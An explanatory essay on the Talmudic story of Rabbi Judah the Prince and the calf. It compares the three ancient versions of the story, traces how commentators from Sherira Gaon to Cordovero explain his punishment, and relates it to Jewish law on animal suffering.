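# Rabbi Judah the Prince and the Calf: A Talmudic Story about Mercy to Animals

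## What does the story say, and how do its versions differ?

In this short story from the rabbinic literature of late antiquity, a calf on its way to slaughter takes refuge with Rabbi Judah, a great sage. He sends it on to slaughter and then suffers for years, until he spares some small animals in his house. The best-known version is in the Babylonian Talmud (Bava Metzia 85a). Two other ancient versions survive, in the Jerusalem Talmud and in Genesis Rabbah, a commentary on Genesis. They differ from the Babylonian version on points that affect what moral one can draw from the story.

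Rabbi Judah the Prince (in Hebrew, Judah ha-Nasi) led the Jews of Roman Palestine around 200 CE and edited the Mishnah, the founding collection of rabbinic law. Later rabbis call him "Rabbi", without a name. The two Talmuds record the discussions that rabbis built around his Mishnah. Scholars in the Land of Israel finished the Jerusalem Talmud around 400. The Babylonian Talmud developed under Persian rule and reached its final form a century or more later.

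Both Talmuds contain halakhah and aggadah. Halakhah is law, the binding rules of conduct and the arguments over them. Aggadah is most of the rest, including stories, biography, moral teaching and interpretation of Scripture. The story of the calf is aggadah, so it comes with no ruling. Jewish law separately prohibits causing animals needless pain, under the name *tza'ar ba'alei chayim*, "the suffering of living creatures". The rabbis disagreed about how much authority this prohibition has. Sefaria's *Animal Cruelty*, a selection from an online library of Jewish texts, includes two Talmudic discussions that differ on this point. In one, the prohibition has the force of Torah law, and in the other, only that of a rabbinic rule. The prohibition does not forbid slaughter for food, and the phrase *tza'ar ba'alei chayim* appears in none of the three versions of the story.

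### The Babylonian version

A calf being taken to slaughter goes to Rabbi Judah, hangs its head in the corner of his garment and weeps. He tells it, "Go, for this you were created." It is then decreed that, since he shows no mercy, sufferings should come upon him.

His sufferings last until the day his maidservant, sweeping the house, begins to sweep out some young weasels. He tells her, "Let them be," and quotes Psalm 145:9, "His mercies are over all His works." A second verdict then reverses the first: since he is merciful, let us be merciful to him.

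The Aramaic introduces these verdicts only with "they said". The translation in Hadran's *Bava Metzia 85*, a study page with the Aramaic and English side by side, places the speakers "in Heaven". Ten Minutes of Talmud's commentary *Is Suffering "Good for the Soul"?* (2016) adds angels in square brackets. The meaning is hard to mistake even without these additions, since the speakers hand out illness and health.

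The verdicts and the psalm in the Babylonian version share one Hebrew and Aramaic root for mercy, *r-ḥ-m*. Rabbi Judah does not show mercy, the psalm attributes it to God, and then Rabbi Judah shows it and receives it. This version therefore attributes what went wrong to a lack of mercy, but it does not specify what mercy would have required of him. He might have bought the calf to save its life, comforted it, or merely kept quiet. We never learn in any version what became of the calf.

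The spared animals are called *karkushta* in Aramaic, usually translated as "weasel," though some translators prefer rats or kittens. Kittens are hard to reconcile with a proverb elsewhere in the Talmud (Sanhedrin 105a) in which the *karkushta* and the cat, under different names, feast together. The choice affects the story's tone, because sparing kittens is easy. The weasel of rabbinic literature, according to the Jewish Encyclopedia's *Weasel*, is an unclean animal that lives on dung-heaps and in cracks in walls, kills creatures larger than itself, attacks corpses and pierces the skulls of hens. Rabbi Judah had told the calf what it was for, but he lets the weasels stay without asking about their purpose, even though nobody in his household had a use for them.

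### Sufferings of love

The Babylonian editors included the story primarily to compare two men's pain rather than to teach a lesson about animals.

The other man is Rabbi Elazar son of Rabbi Shimon, who went to extraordinary lengths to suffer in this world. Ten Minutes of Talmud explains the belief behind this, that a person who accepts pain as a loving gift from God atones for his sins now and earns a greater reward in the world to come. When Rabbi Judah hears of Rabbi Elazar's greatness, he exclaims that sufferings are dear and takes thirteen years of them upon himself.

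Rabbi Judah suffers for six years from an illness called *tzemirta*, probably kidney stones, and for seven from another called *tzafdina*. The editors also record a variant tradition that reverses the numbers. His stableman, who is richer than the king of Persia, feeds the livestock when Rabbi Judah goes to the latrine so that their lowing will cover his screams, but sailors out at sea still hear him.

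The meaning of *tzafdina* is less certain. Hadran translates it as "scurvy", and Talmudology's *Bava Metzia 85* cites the physician Avraham Steinberg, who reads it the same way because *tzafdina* made the gums bleed. Yehuda Zadik, writing on the history of medicine, doubts this because nothing in the Talmud's picture of Rabbi Judah's diet and way of life suggests malnutrition, and scurvy does not usually cause pain in the mouth. He thinks the word loosely covers a range of mouth disorders, perhaps of the teeth or gums. If he is right, the Babylonian account is closer to the other two versions, in which Rabbi Judah has toothache, than the English translations suggest.

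Even so, the editors rank Rabbi Judah second to Rabbi Elazar, because Rabbi Elazar's sufferings came and left through love, whereas Rabbi Judah's came and left through a *ma'aseh*. The word can mean an incident or a deed. Hadran prints the milder "incident"; "deed" would put more emphasis on what Rabbi Judah did. The story of the calf then answers the question of what the *ma'aseh* was.

The Talmud gives two accounts of why Rabbi Judah suffered for thirteen years. In the first, he volunteers for the pain out of admiration for Rabbi Elazar. In the second, he suffers because he failed to show mercy to a calf. Ten Minutes of Talmud reads the second account as the Talmud's objection to the first, and the order of the passage supports that reading. A reader could reconcile the two by saying that he asked for suffering and heaven used the calf as the occasion to send it, but the editors leave them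 unreconciled.

The rabbis' suffering also helped other people, so it was more than a penalty. While Rabbi Elazar suffered, nobody died before their time. While Rabbi Judah suffered, the world needed no rain. The passage presents this as a kindness, since one rabbi compares a day of rain to a day of judgment. The ground stayed so wet that when someone pulled up a radish, the hole filled with water.

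### The versions from the Land of Israel

The story appears in the Jerusalem Talmud, in tractate Kilayim (9:3) and in a parallel passage in Ketubot, chapter 12. It also appears in Genesis Rabbah (33:3). Sefaria's *Bereshit Rabbah* dates that commentary to about 400 CE, while Yael Wilfand, in a commentary on *Genesis Rabbah*, puts it in the fifth century, after the Jerusalem Talmud. The Jerusalem Talmud and Genesis Rabbah were therefore both compiled before the Babylonian Talmud.

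| | Babylonian Talmud | Jerusalem Talmud | Genesis Rabbah |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calf | Hides its head in his garment and weeps | Bellows and says "Rabbi, save me!" | Bellows, as if to say "save me" |
| His answer | "Go, for this you were created" | "For this you were created" | "What can I do for you? For this you were created" |
| The affliction | Thirteen years of *tzemirta* and *tzafdina* | Thirteen years of toothache | Thirteen years of toothache |
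| Heaven's reason | He showed no mercy | None | None |
| The animals spared | Young weasels, from his maidservant's broom | A nest of mice or rats, from unnamed people | A creeping thing, from his daughter |
| The cure | Mercy from heaven in return for his own | Sparing the nest; then, in a second account, Elijah's touch | Elijah's touch |
| Good to others | No need of rain | No deaths in childbirth, no miscarriages | No miscarriages, no pain in childbirth |

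Storytellers changed the illness, the animals and the people with the broom from version to version. Little stays the same across the three versions except the number thirteen, the verse from Psalm 145 and the claim that the calf was created to be slaughtered. All three make that claim in the same two Hebrew words, *lekhakh notzarta*, although the surrounding text is in Aramaic.

The words around that line differ between versions. He says "Go" only in the Babylonian version, to a calf that has already buried its head in his clothes. In Genesis Rabbah he first asks what he can do for the calf, which sounds more like helplessness than dismissal. In the Jerusalem Talmud the calf addresses him by his title and asks in plain words for its life, so he cannot have misunderstood, and he answers only that it was created for this purpose. Which version is harshest is a matter of taste, but the one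 in Genesis Rabbah is surely the mildest.

The Jerusalem Talmud tells the story as part of an account of Rabbi Judah's life. The discussion starts from a Mishnah about the cloth of burial shrouds, moves to Rabbi Judah's deathbed instructions, and then turns to his seventeen years in the Galilean city of Sepphoris, during thirteen of which he had toothache. The narrator asks why he had the toothache and answers with the calf, then asks how the toothache was healed and answers with the nest. This makes the link between the calf and the pain explicit, but heaven gives no verdict and nobody accuses Rabbi Judah of lacking mercy. The closest the text comes to giving a reason is the psalm that Rabbi Judah himself quotes when he stops the killing.

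Weisberg (2022), in *Nonhuman Others*, translates the spared pests as "a nest of mice", while the English in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Kilayim.9.2.32* has "a burrow of rats". Weisberg compares the passage with stories from the same Talmud in which villagers come to a sage, Rabbi Pinhas ben Yair, because mice have eaten their grain. He summons the mice and reports their complaint that the villagers have not tithed the grain. At the villagers' request, he guarantees that the mice will leave the grain alone if it is tithed, and the damage stops. Shemesh (2020), in *Rabbis Versus Harmful Mice*, treats these tales as displays of a sage's miraculous power to protect people from a harmful animal. Rabbi Judah, by contrast, tells the people to leave the nest alone without asking for any bargain, and his only reason is that God's mercy covers everything God made.

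The small animals are in greater danger in the Jerusalem Talmud and Genesis Rabbah than in the Babylonian Talmud. In the Babylonian version, the maidservant is sweeping the weasels out of the house, which may or may not kill them. In the Jerusalem Talmud people are already killing the mice, and in Genesis Rabbah Rabbi Judah's daughter is about to kill the creeping thing.

Genesis Rabbah needs the most careful reading because its translators have added explanations. Rabbi Judah is studying Torah in front of the Babylonian synagogue in Sepphoris when the calf passes. In the English of Sefaria's *Bereishit Rabba 33 Core Text*, he then suffers toothache as a punishment for his heartlessness, but the translator added the words about punishment, in square brackets. Collins (1910), in *The Wisdom of Israel*, also writes that he "was punished", without brackets. The Hebrew reads "and Rabbi had pain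 in his teeth for thirteen years", joined to the refusal by a simple "and".

Both translations also place the episode of the creeping thing at the end of the thirteen years, which makes it look like the turning point. The Aramaic phrase means only "some time later", and no recovery follows. Someone reading only this version, without the translators' help, could take the toothache for bad luck.

Rabbi Judah recovers later in the text, as a result of a quarrel with his colleague Rabbi Hiyya, and no animal is involved. Rabbi Judah used to say that if Rav Huna, the head of the Jewish community in Babylonia, ever came to the Land of Israel, he would give way to him. One day Rabbi Hiyya announced that Rav Huna was outside. Rabbi Judah turned pale, and Rabbi Hiyya explained that it was Rav Huna's coffin that had arrived. Rabbi Judah was displeased, and Rabbi Hiyya stayed away for thirty days. After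 that the prophet Elijah came in the likeness of Rabbi Hiyya, laid his hand on Rabbi Judah's aching teeth and healed them. Rabbi Judah credited Rabbi Hiyya with the cure and from then on treated him with honour.

The Jerusalem Talmud contains the same episode a few lines after the nest of mice, so it gives two cures for one toothache without choosing between them. It adds that during the thirteen years of the toothache, no woman in the Land of Israel had died in childbirth or miscarried. When the two men talk and find that the tooth has healed, one of them (the text is unclear which) cries woe to the country's pregnant women, who have lost their protection. The claim that mercy to small animals healed Rabbi Judah is therefore firm in the Babylonian Talmud, explicit in the Jerusalem Talmud but alongside a rival explanation, and absent from Genesis Rabbah.

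Still, the story fits its place in Genesis Rabbah. Section 33 explains the verse "God remembered Noah and every living thing" that was with him in the ark. Its third part collects teachings on Psalm 145:9, the verse that Rabbi Judah quotes, and includes a story about a drought just before the one about the calf. Rabbi Tanhuma has proclaimed three days of fasting, but no rain has fallen. He tells the people to have compassion on one another so that God will have compassion on them. They then catch a man giving money to his former wife and suspect wrongdoing, but he explains that he saw her in distress and pitied her. Rabbi Tanhuma cites the man's pity to God as a reason to show mercy, and it rains. The Babylonian verdicts spell out the same exchange of mercy for mercy within the calf story. In Genesis Rabbah it appears in the neighboring drought story, where Rabbi Tanhuma applies it to people.

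Animals do appear earlier in the section, under Psalm 36:7: "Man and beast You save, O Lord." Alexander the Great visits King Kazia, who rules beyond the mountains of darkness, and watches him settle a dispute between two men who each insist that a buried treasure belongs to the other. The king has their children marry and share it. Alexander admits that at home he would have killed both men and kept the treasure. The king asks whether Alexander's country has rain and sun, and whether it has sheep and goats. He then tells Alexander that the rain and sun come for the sake of the cattle, not for his. Wilfand reads the exchange chiefly as an attack on Rome, with Alexander representing the empire, and as an answer to the question of why God lets unjust societies prosper. But the insult works only if God would send rain for animals even when the people deserved nothing, and it is odd to find that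 idea near a story in which a sage tells a calf that it exists to be killed.

The earliest of the three versions may have been a bare anecdote about toothache that gained its moral on the way to Babylonia, but the dates of the compilations do not prove this, since a late book can preserve an early tale. Scholars have argued that Genesis Rabbah has the older form of the Alexander story, although its editors worked after those of the Jerusalem Talmud. Wilfand prefers to explain the differences there by how each set of editors used the story, and the same approach suits the story of the calf. Editors recording Rabbi Judah's life needed a cause for a famous toothache, and those collecting teachings on God's mercy needed an example. The Babylonian editors wanted to show why his pain ranked below Rabbi Elazar's, so they needed him to have done something wrong.

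## Why was Rabbi Judah punished if the slaughter was permitted?

Jewish law allows people to slaughter a calf for food, and Rabbi Judah did not even slaughter this one. Other people were taking it to slaughter, and he declined to interfere and told it his reason. It is hard to see why heaven punished him. A commentary from Nefesh, an association of Orthodox Jewish mental health professionals, adds that the cure is as puzzling as the offence, since people normally keep rodents out of their houses and letting a few stay is no great kindness. The commentator wonders whether the Talmud is promoting something like Jainism, the Indian religion whose strictest followers try not to step on insects.

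Rabbi Judah did give the calf a reason. Written out in full, it is a short argument:

1. God created this calf for slaughter.
2. What God created an animal for settles how one may answer its plea.
3. So Rabbi Judah owes the calf no mercy and may send it on.

Rabbi Judah says only that the calf exists to be slaughtered. His argument also needs a link between the calf's purpose and how it may be treated, which he leaves unstated, because a calf could be meant for food and still deserve a kind word or an hour's rest. The same Hebrew phrase occurs in Avot, a tractate of his own Mishnah, where a sage warns students against taking credit for learning much Torah, "because for this you were created". Being created to learn leaves the student no grounds for pride, but having a purpose does not obviously remove anyone's claim to mercy.

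The Torah permits people to eat meat when they crave it (Deuteronomy 12:20), and this permission doesn't depend on what cattle were created for. The slaughter would have been just as lawful if Rabbi Judah had said nothing.

Some commentators deny that God made the calf for slaughter, or at least for slaughter at that time. Others deny that the calf's purpose determined how Rabbi Judah should treat it. One can also hold, without disputing his argument, that God judges great men by a stricter standard. A good explanation of the punishment should also make sense of the cure, which came after Rabbi Judah spared the weasels.

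### Sherira Gaon's responsum

The earliest extended answer seems to be a letter by Sherira Gaon, who headed the Babylonian academy of Pumbedita in the late tenth century. "Gaon" (plural "Geonim") was the title of the heads of the Babylonian academies. Jews from many countries sent them questions, and a written reply is called a responsum. Posen Library's *Responsum* contains Franz Kobler's English translation of Sherira's letter.

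The man who wrote to Sherira asked whether the story meant that one should not slaughter an animal, or should not kill kittens (Kobler's word for the weasels) or animals that do harm.

According to Sherira, the law lets people kill harmful animals, such as snakes, scorpions, lions and wolves, in any way they like. They should not kill harmless creatures that they do not need for food or healing, and they may not even make them suffer. He says the weasels are harmless, so it was right to save them, but nobody has a duty to rescue an animal that people need for food, such as the calf.

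This answers the question, but it makes Rabbi Judah's cure seem an oddly large reward. If people should not kill harmless animals anyway, he did little more than stop his maidservant from breaking a rule, yet heaven fully forgave him.

Sherira then denies that Rabbi Judah's suffering was punishment for a trespass. He says God sends such suffering to great and chosen men, whom he treats more strictly than others because people learn from what they do. Sherira supports this with two earlier rabbis' readings of the Psalms. One of them, Rabbi Ahai, took the words "round about Him it stormeth mightily" (Psalm 50:3) to mean that God is exacting to a hair's breadth with those closest to him. His reading plays on the similar Hebrew words for "storm" and "hair".

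Divine strictness could explain why Rabbi Judah suffered for thirteen years over one remark, but not what was wrong with the remark. Sherira evidently saw this, because he goes on to describe a fault. The calf had run from the knife and buried its head between Rabbi Judah's knees, and handing it over at once "appeared as a particular cruelty". A merciful man would at least have let it stay for a while. Sherira does not say that Rabbi Judah should have saved the calf's life, although Rabbi Judah could presumably have afforded to buy it, since even his stableman was richer than the king of Persia.

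Sherira focuses mostly on the people who might have been watching. They would have learned mercy if they saw Rabbi Judah shelter the calf, but seeing him hand it over without pity might have hardened them towards other people and towards animals that are harmless and not needed.

This reading fits the Babylonian wording, in which the first thing Rabbi Judah says to the calf is "Go". It also fits the scene with the weasels, where he has an audience, the maidservant, and teaches her mercy with a verse. But it makes the calf almost incidental. The Talmud mentions no onlookers, though somebody must have been leading the animal, and heaven's complaint is that Rabbi Judah showed no mercy, not that he set a bad example. If he and the calf had been alone, Sherira could still have called the act cruel, but most of his explanation of why it mattered would no longer apply.

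Sherira also suggests that Rabbi Judah may have suffered because of what he said to the calf. He argues that God permitted people to slaughter animals but did not deprive the animals of their due reward. God denies just recompense to none of his creatures, so every animal that people may kill will be repaid for its pain. God therefore created the calf to receive good and not to suffer evil, but Rabbi Judah told it otherwise.

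Here Sherira attacks the purpose claim directly, but he also appears to accept it. He writes, "It is true that animals have been created for this destiny," and a few lines later he says that the animal is not "by any means created for the purpose of being slaughtered". In Kobler's English these statements contradict each other. The most charitable reading separates destiny from purpose. God knew and allowed that calves would be slaughtered, but did not create them for that. Rabbi Judah would then have been right that the calf was destined for slaughter but wrong that this was why it existed. However, Sherira never draws this distinction explicitly, and he may have started by granting the usual view and then argued himself out of it.

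### Does God repay a slaughtered animal?

Before Sherira, Saadiah Gaon, who headed the academy of Sura earlier in the tenth century, also thought that God would compensate animals. He reached the idea by asking why the Torah commands the sacrifice of innocent animals. As My Jewish Learning's *Afterlife for Animals?* explains, he answered that God had made the time of an animal's slaughter equivalent to the natural lifespan of a human being. He added that if slaughter hurt more than a natural death, a just God would certainly reward the animal for the suffering. Sherira promises a reward without this condition to every animal that people are allowed to kill.

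My Jewish Learning's *Saadiah Gaon* says that Saadiah also believed God created the world for human benefit. If one can believe both that the world exists for people and that God repays the animals they eat, then recompense does not by itself refute what Rabbi Judah said. Sherira must also assume that God made each creature for the sake of the good he finally gives it.

The belief that God will recompense the calf for its pain could even make it easier to turn the animal away, because the man who sends it to the slaughterer might feel less guilty.

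Moses Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher and legal authority, discusses this line of thought in his *Guide of the Perplexed* (III:17, published in English by CCEL as *Five Theories concerning Providence*). He attributes it to the Mu'tazilites, a school of Muslim theologians who held that God never acts unjustly. He writes that when asked what an animal has done to deserve slaughter, they reply that slaughter is good for it because it will be rewarded in the world to come. They say the same of the flea, the louse and the mouse torn by a cat. Maimonides counts this among the school's absurdities, but he does not blame its followers, because they were trying not to ascribe injustice to God.

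He insists that the idea of a reward for animals is not Jewish. He says the sages of the Talmud do not mention it, and only "some of the later Geonim" accepted it after hearing it from the Mu'tazilites. He names none of them, but the description fits Sherira.

Maimonides himself holds that God's providence watches over individuals only in the human species, because providence is tied to intellect. For other animals it extends to the species, which God supplies with food and the means to survive. A spider catches a fly by chance, not by God's decree. He concludes, "On that account it is allowed, even commanded, to kill animals." The same chapter upholds the ban on causing animals pain for reasons of human character, but on his view the calf is owed nothing that God must repay.

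The calf story does not support Sherira against Maimonides on the narrow question of what the Talmud contains. Nobody in any version promises the calf anything. Heaven judges, afflicts and heals Rabbi Judah, but takes no further notice of the animal.

The chapter is also hard to reconcile with Sherira's claim that the suffering was no punishment. Maimonides insists that all human suffering is deserved, even the pain of a thorn in the hand. He knows the sages' doctrine of "afflictions of love", which would allow God to afflict a man who had not sinned, but he finds no support for it in Scripture. If he is right, Rabbi Judah must have done something wrong. Maimonides also writes that God punishes evil deeds that no prophet has forbidden if common sense warns against them, such as injustice and violence. He is not discussing the calf, and a curt dismissal is milder than violence, but by this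 principle heaven could punish a man who had broken no rule.

Maimonides and Sherira both reject the purpose claim. Earlier in the *Guide* (III:13, CCEL's *The Universe has No other Purpose*), Maimonides argues against the view that God made everything for the sake of human beings. If God could have created people without the heavens, he reasons, then the heavens would be pointless, since they would exist only for the sake of something that could do without them. Even if everything serves people, and people exist to serve God, one can still ask what that service is for, since God gains nothing by it. The only final answer is that God willed it. Maimonides concludes that every being exists "for its own sake" and not on account of anything else.

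He allows exceptions, and thinks it reasonable that plants exist for the animals that eat them. But he makes no such exception for animals and people. He reads even the verse that gives people dominion over the fish as a description of human nature, not of what people were made for.

Sherira and Maimonides disagree about whether God owes a slaughtered calf anything, but they agree that God did not make it to be slaughtered and that people may slaughter it anyway. Both can justify eating meat without Rabbi Judah's premise that calves were created for slaughter. But that premise had serious defenders. *Maimonides’ Critique of Anthropocentrism and Teleology* notes that *The Guide*'s critics on this point included Thomas Aquinas and the Jewish philosopher Gersonides.

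### A different purpose for the calf

Some later commentators accept that the calf had a purpose but say that Rabbi Judah got it wrong. According to Nefesh's summary, the Maharsha (Samuel Eidels, a Polish commentator who died in 1631) blamed him for being too quick to have the calf slaughtered when it could have been used for ploughing.

This explanation is practical, and it gives some content to Sherira's "a while", because the calf could have lived out its working life first. But under it the animal is still a thing for human use, and Rabbi Judah's fault becomes closer to waste than to a failure of mercy. If his fault was to overlook what an animal could do for people, then sparing weasels, which are no use for farm work, was a strange way to put it right.

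Nefesh also gives the views of two other authorities, who supposed that the calf carried the soul of a dead person. In *Ben Yehoyada*, a Talmud commentary by the nineteenth-century Baghdad rabbi Yosef Hayyim, the soul has come back to repair something from its past life. Rabbi Judah ignores its pleading because he believes that it needs slaughter as a punishment. His mistake is to give up on prayer, which could have repaired the soul with less suffering and freed it before the slaughter.

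The Chatam Sofer (Moses Sofer, a leading Hungarian rabbi who died in 1839) read the plea as a request to be slaughtered. The soul wanted Rabbi Judah to slaughter the calf and eat the meat himself, because a meal eaten by so holy a man would raise it to a higher state. In this reading, Rabbi Judah sinned by being too modest, since he thought his own eating was no more special than any other Jew's and sent the calf away.

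This reading is ingenious, but it cannot explain the weasels. They are unclean animals that no observant Jew would eat, so Rabbi Judah could not have corrected his mistake with them. Heaven also credits him with mercy, not with a better opinion of himself. *Ben Yehoyada* offers a better reading, since failing to pray for a suffering soul is at least a failure of mercy. But the story never says that the calf had a human soul, and nothing in it suggests that the weasels did. Saadiah would have dismissed both readings because he rejected reincarnation as foreign to Judaism.

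Both commentators also make the problem easier by treating the calf as really a person, which would help explain why heaven took its tears seriously. Heaven's response is harder to explain if the calf was an ordinary animal.

### Mercy whatever the purpose

The sixteenth-century mystic Moses Cordovero treats the calf as an actual animal in *How a person should conduct themself with Wisdom*, the third chapter of *Tomer Devorah* ("The Palm Tree of Deborah"), his handbook on imitating God's attributes. Cordovero writes that God made everything with Wisdom (Psalm 104:24) and that Wisdom despises nothing that exists. A person's compassion should likewise extend to all of creation, including plants and lifeless things. He finds the same principle behind the rabbis' warning against treating food with disrespect.

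Cordovero holds that suffering comes from God's strict judgment and that compassion protects against it, and he applies this to both halves of the story. Rabbi Judah had no pity on the calf, so judgment reached him, and when he pitied the weasel he was safe again. Unlike Sherira, who denies that the suffering was retribution, Cordovero says plainly that Rabbi Judah was punished.

Nefesh groups Cordovero's reading with the Maharsha's, as a lesson about valuing things properly. Cordovero does say that one should not disparage any creature, but he faults Rabbi Judah for a lack of pity. He can therefore explain why sparing the weasels ended the punishment, which the Maharsha cannot. Rabbi Judah showed the weasels the pity he had not shown the calf, and it hardly matters that the weasels are trivial or that sparing them took little effort.

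The verse Rabbi Judah quotes over the weasels supports the same reading. "His mercies are over all His works" bases mercy on God having made a creature, without mentioning what He made it for, and God made the calf too. Rabbi Judah does not take back what he told the calf, and he may still have believed that calves are for eating. But he no longer decides whether to be merciful based on an animal's purpose. If he had reasoned this way thirteen years earlier, he could not have answered the calf as he did.

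My Jewish Learning's *Compassion and Tzedakah* reaches a similar conclusion without the mysticism. It suggests that cold calculation is no substitute for compassion, even when the calculation is justified. The Nefesh commentator instead faults Rabbi Judah for a trace of callousness that nobody else could have seen and that counted as sin only in a man of his stature. That reading seems too delicate, since he said the words aloud to an animal that was crying into his clothes.

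This does not settle what Rabbi Judah should have done. Cordovero himself allows people to kill animals when they need to, but asks them to choose a good death for the animal, with a carefully inspected knife. If the calf was needed for food, he cannot object to the slaughter itself. Some texts of the chapter end with a line that goes further, permitting people to kill an animal if this raises it from the level of an animal to that of a human. Aharon Varady, who revised the English translation, suspects that a later editor added the line to bring Cordovero into line with the school of Isaac Luria, another mystic of the period. The suspicion is reasonable, because the line fits poorly with what comes before it. It would mean that the calf had a purpose in being eaten, which is close to what Rabbi Judah told it.

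The cure is no more specific. *Moses and the Kid, Judah and the Calf* (2023) describes an encounter with an animal that transforms Rabbi Judah's life, but the only new behaviour the Talmud records is that he let some weasels stay in the house. It does not mention him later saving a calf or giving up meat. Sparing the weasels left his floor slightly dirtier, but he did not have to give up any food, since nobody was going to eat them.

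## Does the story create a duty to animals in Jewish law?

A story in the Talmud does not create a legal duty just because heaven takes a side in it. Rabbis derive binding rules from the Torah's commandments, rabbinic enactments and arguments about both, and no one in the calf story cites a rule. Bleich, an Orthodox scholar of Jewish law, surveys the legal sources in *Judaism and Animal Experimentation* (1986). In his view, the biblical verses on God's care for animals do not establish duties either, including the one Rabbi Judah quotes over the weasels. He thinks they show that compassion to animals is a "good deed". Whether Rabbi Judah had a legal duty to the calf or the weasels therefore depends on the rules.

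### What a passerby owes an animal

The main debate about *tza'ar ba'alei chayim* is in the same tractate as the Babylonian calf story (Bava Metzia 32b). It is about Exodus 23:5, which tells a person who sees his enemy's donkey collapsed under its load to help release it. The rabbis ask whether Torah law is concerned here with the animal's pain or only with something else, such as the owner's goods.

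One argument in Sefaria's *Bava Metzia 32b* starts from the rule that a passerby must also help load an animal. If he must help load it, he must surely help unload it, because unloading is more pressing. The animal's pain would explain why, since a donkey suffers under a load that has crushed it but not while it waits for one. An objector suggests that the reason is money, because the owner of a collapsed donkey could lose his goods. But a delay in loading can also cost him money, if he misses the market or thieves come, so the argument concludes that the animal's pain is what makes unloading more pressing.

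The opposing argument relies on a case in the Mishnah. If a donkey's owner sits down and tells a passerby to unload it alone, since the commandment is the passerby's, the passerby is exempt. The argument is that the donkey suffers just as much whether or not its owner helps, so the Torah's concern cannot have been its pain. The reply is that the passerby may be exempt only from working for free, and must still unload the donkey for pay.

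Rava, a Babylonian sage, holds that Torah law requires people to prevent animal suffering. The passage attributes the opposite view to Rabbi Yosei the Galilean. According to *The Basics of Tzaar Baalei Chayim* (2021), a guide from the kosher certification agency Star-K, most medieval authorities agreed with Rava, but some considered the prohibition rabbinic. One commentary, the Nimukei Yosef, suggests that the Torah forbids causing significant pain and that the rabbis extended the ban to lesser pain.

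Nobody in this debate mentions Rabbi Judah's calf, but the question bears on his case because he only declined to help the animal. Bleich points out that both sides forbid outright cruelty and differ mainly over the duty to help. Joseph Babad, in his legal commentary *Minhat Hinnukh*, concludes that a person must rescue an animal from pain only if the prohibition comes from the Torah. If it is rabbinic, it only forbids cruelty.

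Even on Rava's view, Rabbi Judah had no duty to save the calf from slaughter. God permits Noah and his descendants to eat animals (Genesis 9:3), and Maimonides says the rules of slaughter, such as using a sharp knife, are meant to give the animal the easiest death. The duty to relieve an animal's pain comes from a rule about crushing loads, and the rabbis on 32b do not discuss fear. One would have to stretch that rule to argue that it required Rabbi Judah to calm the calf or let it rest, as Sherira wanted.

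The exception for human need extends well beyond food. Moses Isserles, the sixteenth-century Polish authority known as the Rema, rules in his glosses on the *Shulchan Arukh*, the standard code of Jewish law, that an act needed for healing "or for other matters" does not violate the prohibition. Authorities disagree about how serious the need must be. Most accept even financial gain, but Joseph Teumim, an eighteenth-century commentator, thought only a great need could justify the pain. He therefore refused to let a man break a small bone in the wings of his exotic birds to keep them from flying away.

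The maidservant is hard to fault by either standard, since she could sweep the weasels out without hurting them. Killing them for no reason would be wrong, as Sherira ruled.

### Imitating God or training people

The Chatam Sofer, who thought the calf was a soul asking Rabbi Judah to eat it, treats Psalm 145:9 as a source of obligation in his notes on Bava Metzia 32b. By itself, "His mercies are over all His works" only describes God. But the Torah tells people to walk in God's ways (Deuteronomy 28:9), which Maimonides takes to mean that they must be merciful as God is merciful. If God's mercy covers animals, then theirs must too. Bleich retells a perhaps apocryphal anecdote about a leader of the Musar movement, a Jewish movement for ethical self-improvement, who insisted on feeding his cat himself because he wanted to imitate God.

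On this reading, Rabbi Judah was reminding his maidservant of a duty when he quoted the psalm, and he may have neglected the same duty when the calf came to him. But the Chatam Sofer allows wide exceptions to this duty. In the same notes, he cites Genesis 1:28 as giving people full mastery over animals, and he exempts whatever people do for their benefit, honour or financial gain. Elsewhere he seems to say that people have a duty to rescue only their own animals from pain. The calf was being taken to slaughter for food, and nothing in the story suggests that Rabbi Judah owned it.

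Bleich thinks it more likely that the rules about animals exist to improve people. Maimonides explains the ban on causing animals pain this way (*Guide* III:17), and says that eating a limb cut from a living animal would make cruelty a habit (III:48). One case on 32b fits this explanation well. A man meets a friend whose donkey needs unloading and an enemy whose donkey needs loading. He should help the enemy first, to overcome his own ill will, even though the friend's donkey is in pain.

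*Sefer ha-Hinnukh*, a medieval Spanish guide to the commandments, applies this reasoning to the ban on muzzling an ox while it threshes (no. 596). Letting the ox eat some of the grain it is working on trains a person to treat other people fairly. The book adds that animals "were not created other than to serve us". This is a broader form of Rabbi Judah's claim about the calf's purpose, but it does not cancel the duty of kindness, and the ox must still have its share. The claim even strengthens the argument, because a man who is considerate to a creature made for his use should find it easier to be fair to a hired worker.

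Someone who accepts this account can agree with Rabbi Judah that the calf was created for slaughter and still blame him for turning it away without pity. *Tza'ar Ba'alei Ḥayim*, a chapter of the present-day legal code Peninei Halakha, likewise calls compassion for animals a commandment, quotes the sages' teaching that animals were created to serve people, and says that the two values must be balanced.

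A problem with the character account is that an animal's pain seems to matter only because of its effect on people. Maimonides does not hold this account consistently. Also in III:48, he explains the Torah's ban on slaughtering an animal and its young on the same day by appealing to the mother's anguish, and sees "no difference regarding this pain between man and the other animals". Bleich acknowledges that Maimonides' concern here is for the animal. Nachmanides, the thirteenth-century Spanish commentator, rejected this explanation and held that the commandment exists to rid people of callousness.

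### Rabbi Judah's mules

In another Talmudic story about Rabbi Judah and animals (Babylonian Talmud, Hullin 7b), a guest explicitly raises *tza'ar ba'alei chayim*. He is Rabbi Phinehas ben Yair, the sage who bargained with the mice. According to Hadran's *Chullin 7*, he is known for never dining at other people's tables, so Rabbi Judah beams when Rabbi Phinehas accepts his invitation. But Rabbi Phinehas happens to arrive by an entrance where white mules are standing. The rabbis considered these animals deadly, and he asks how he can eat in a house with the Angel of Death in it.

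Rabbi Judah comes out and offers to sell the mules. Rabbi Phinehas replies that this would place a stumbling block before the blind (Leviticus 19:14), since the danger would pass to the buyer. Rabbi Judah offers to give up ownership of them, but Rabbi Phinehas objects that they would then do more damage. Rabbi Judah offers to maim them (by removing their hooves in Hadran's translation, by hamstringing them in Bleich's), but that would cause suffering to animals. Finally he offers to kill them, and Rabbi Phinehas cites the ban on wanton destruction (Deuteronomy 20:19). Rabbi Judah keeps pleading until a mountain rises between them, and he weeps.

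Later authorities did draw law from the story of Rabbi Phinehas. It contains more legal material than the story of the calf, because Rabbi Phinehas answers most of Rabbi Judah's offers with a legal prohibition.

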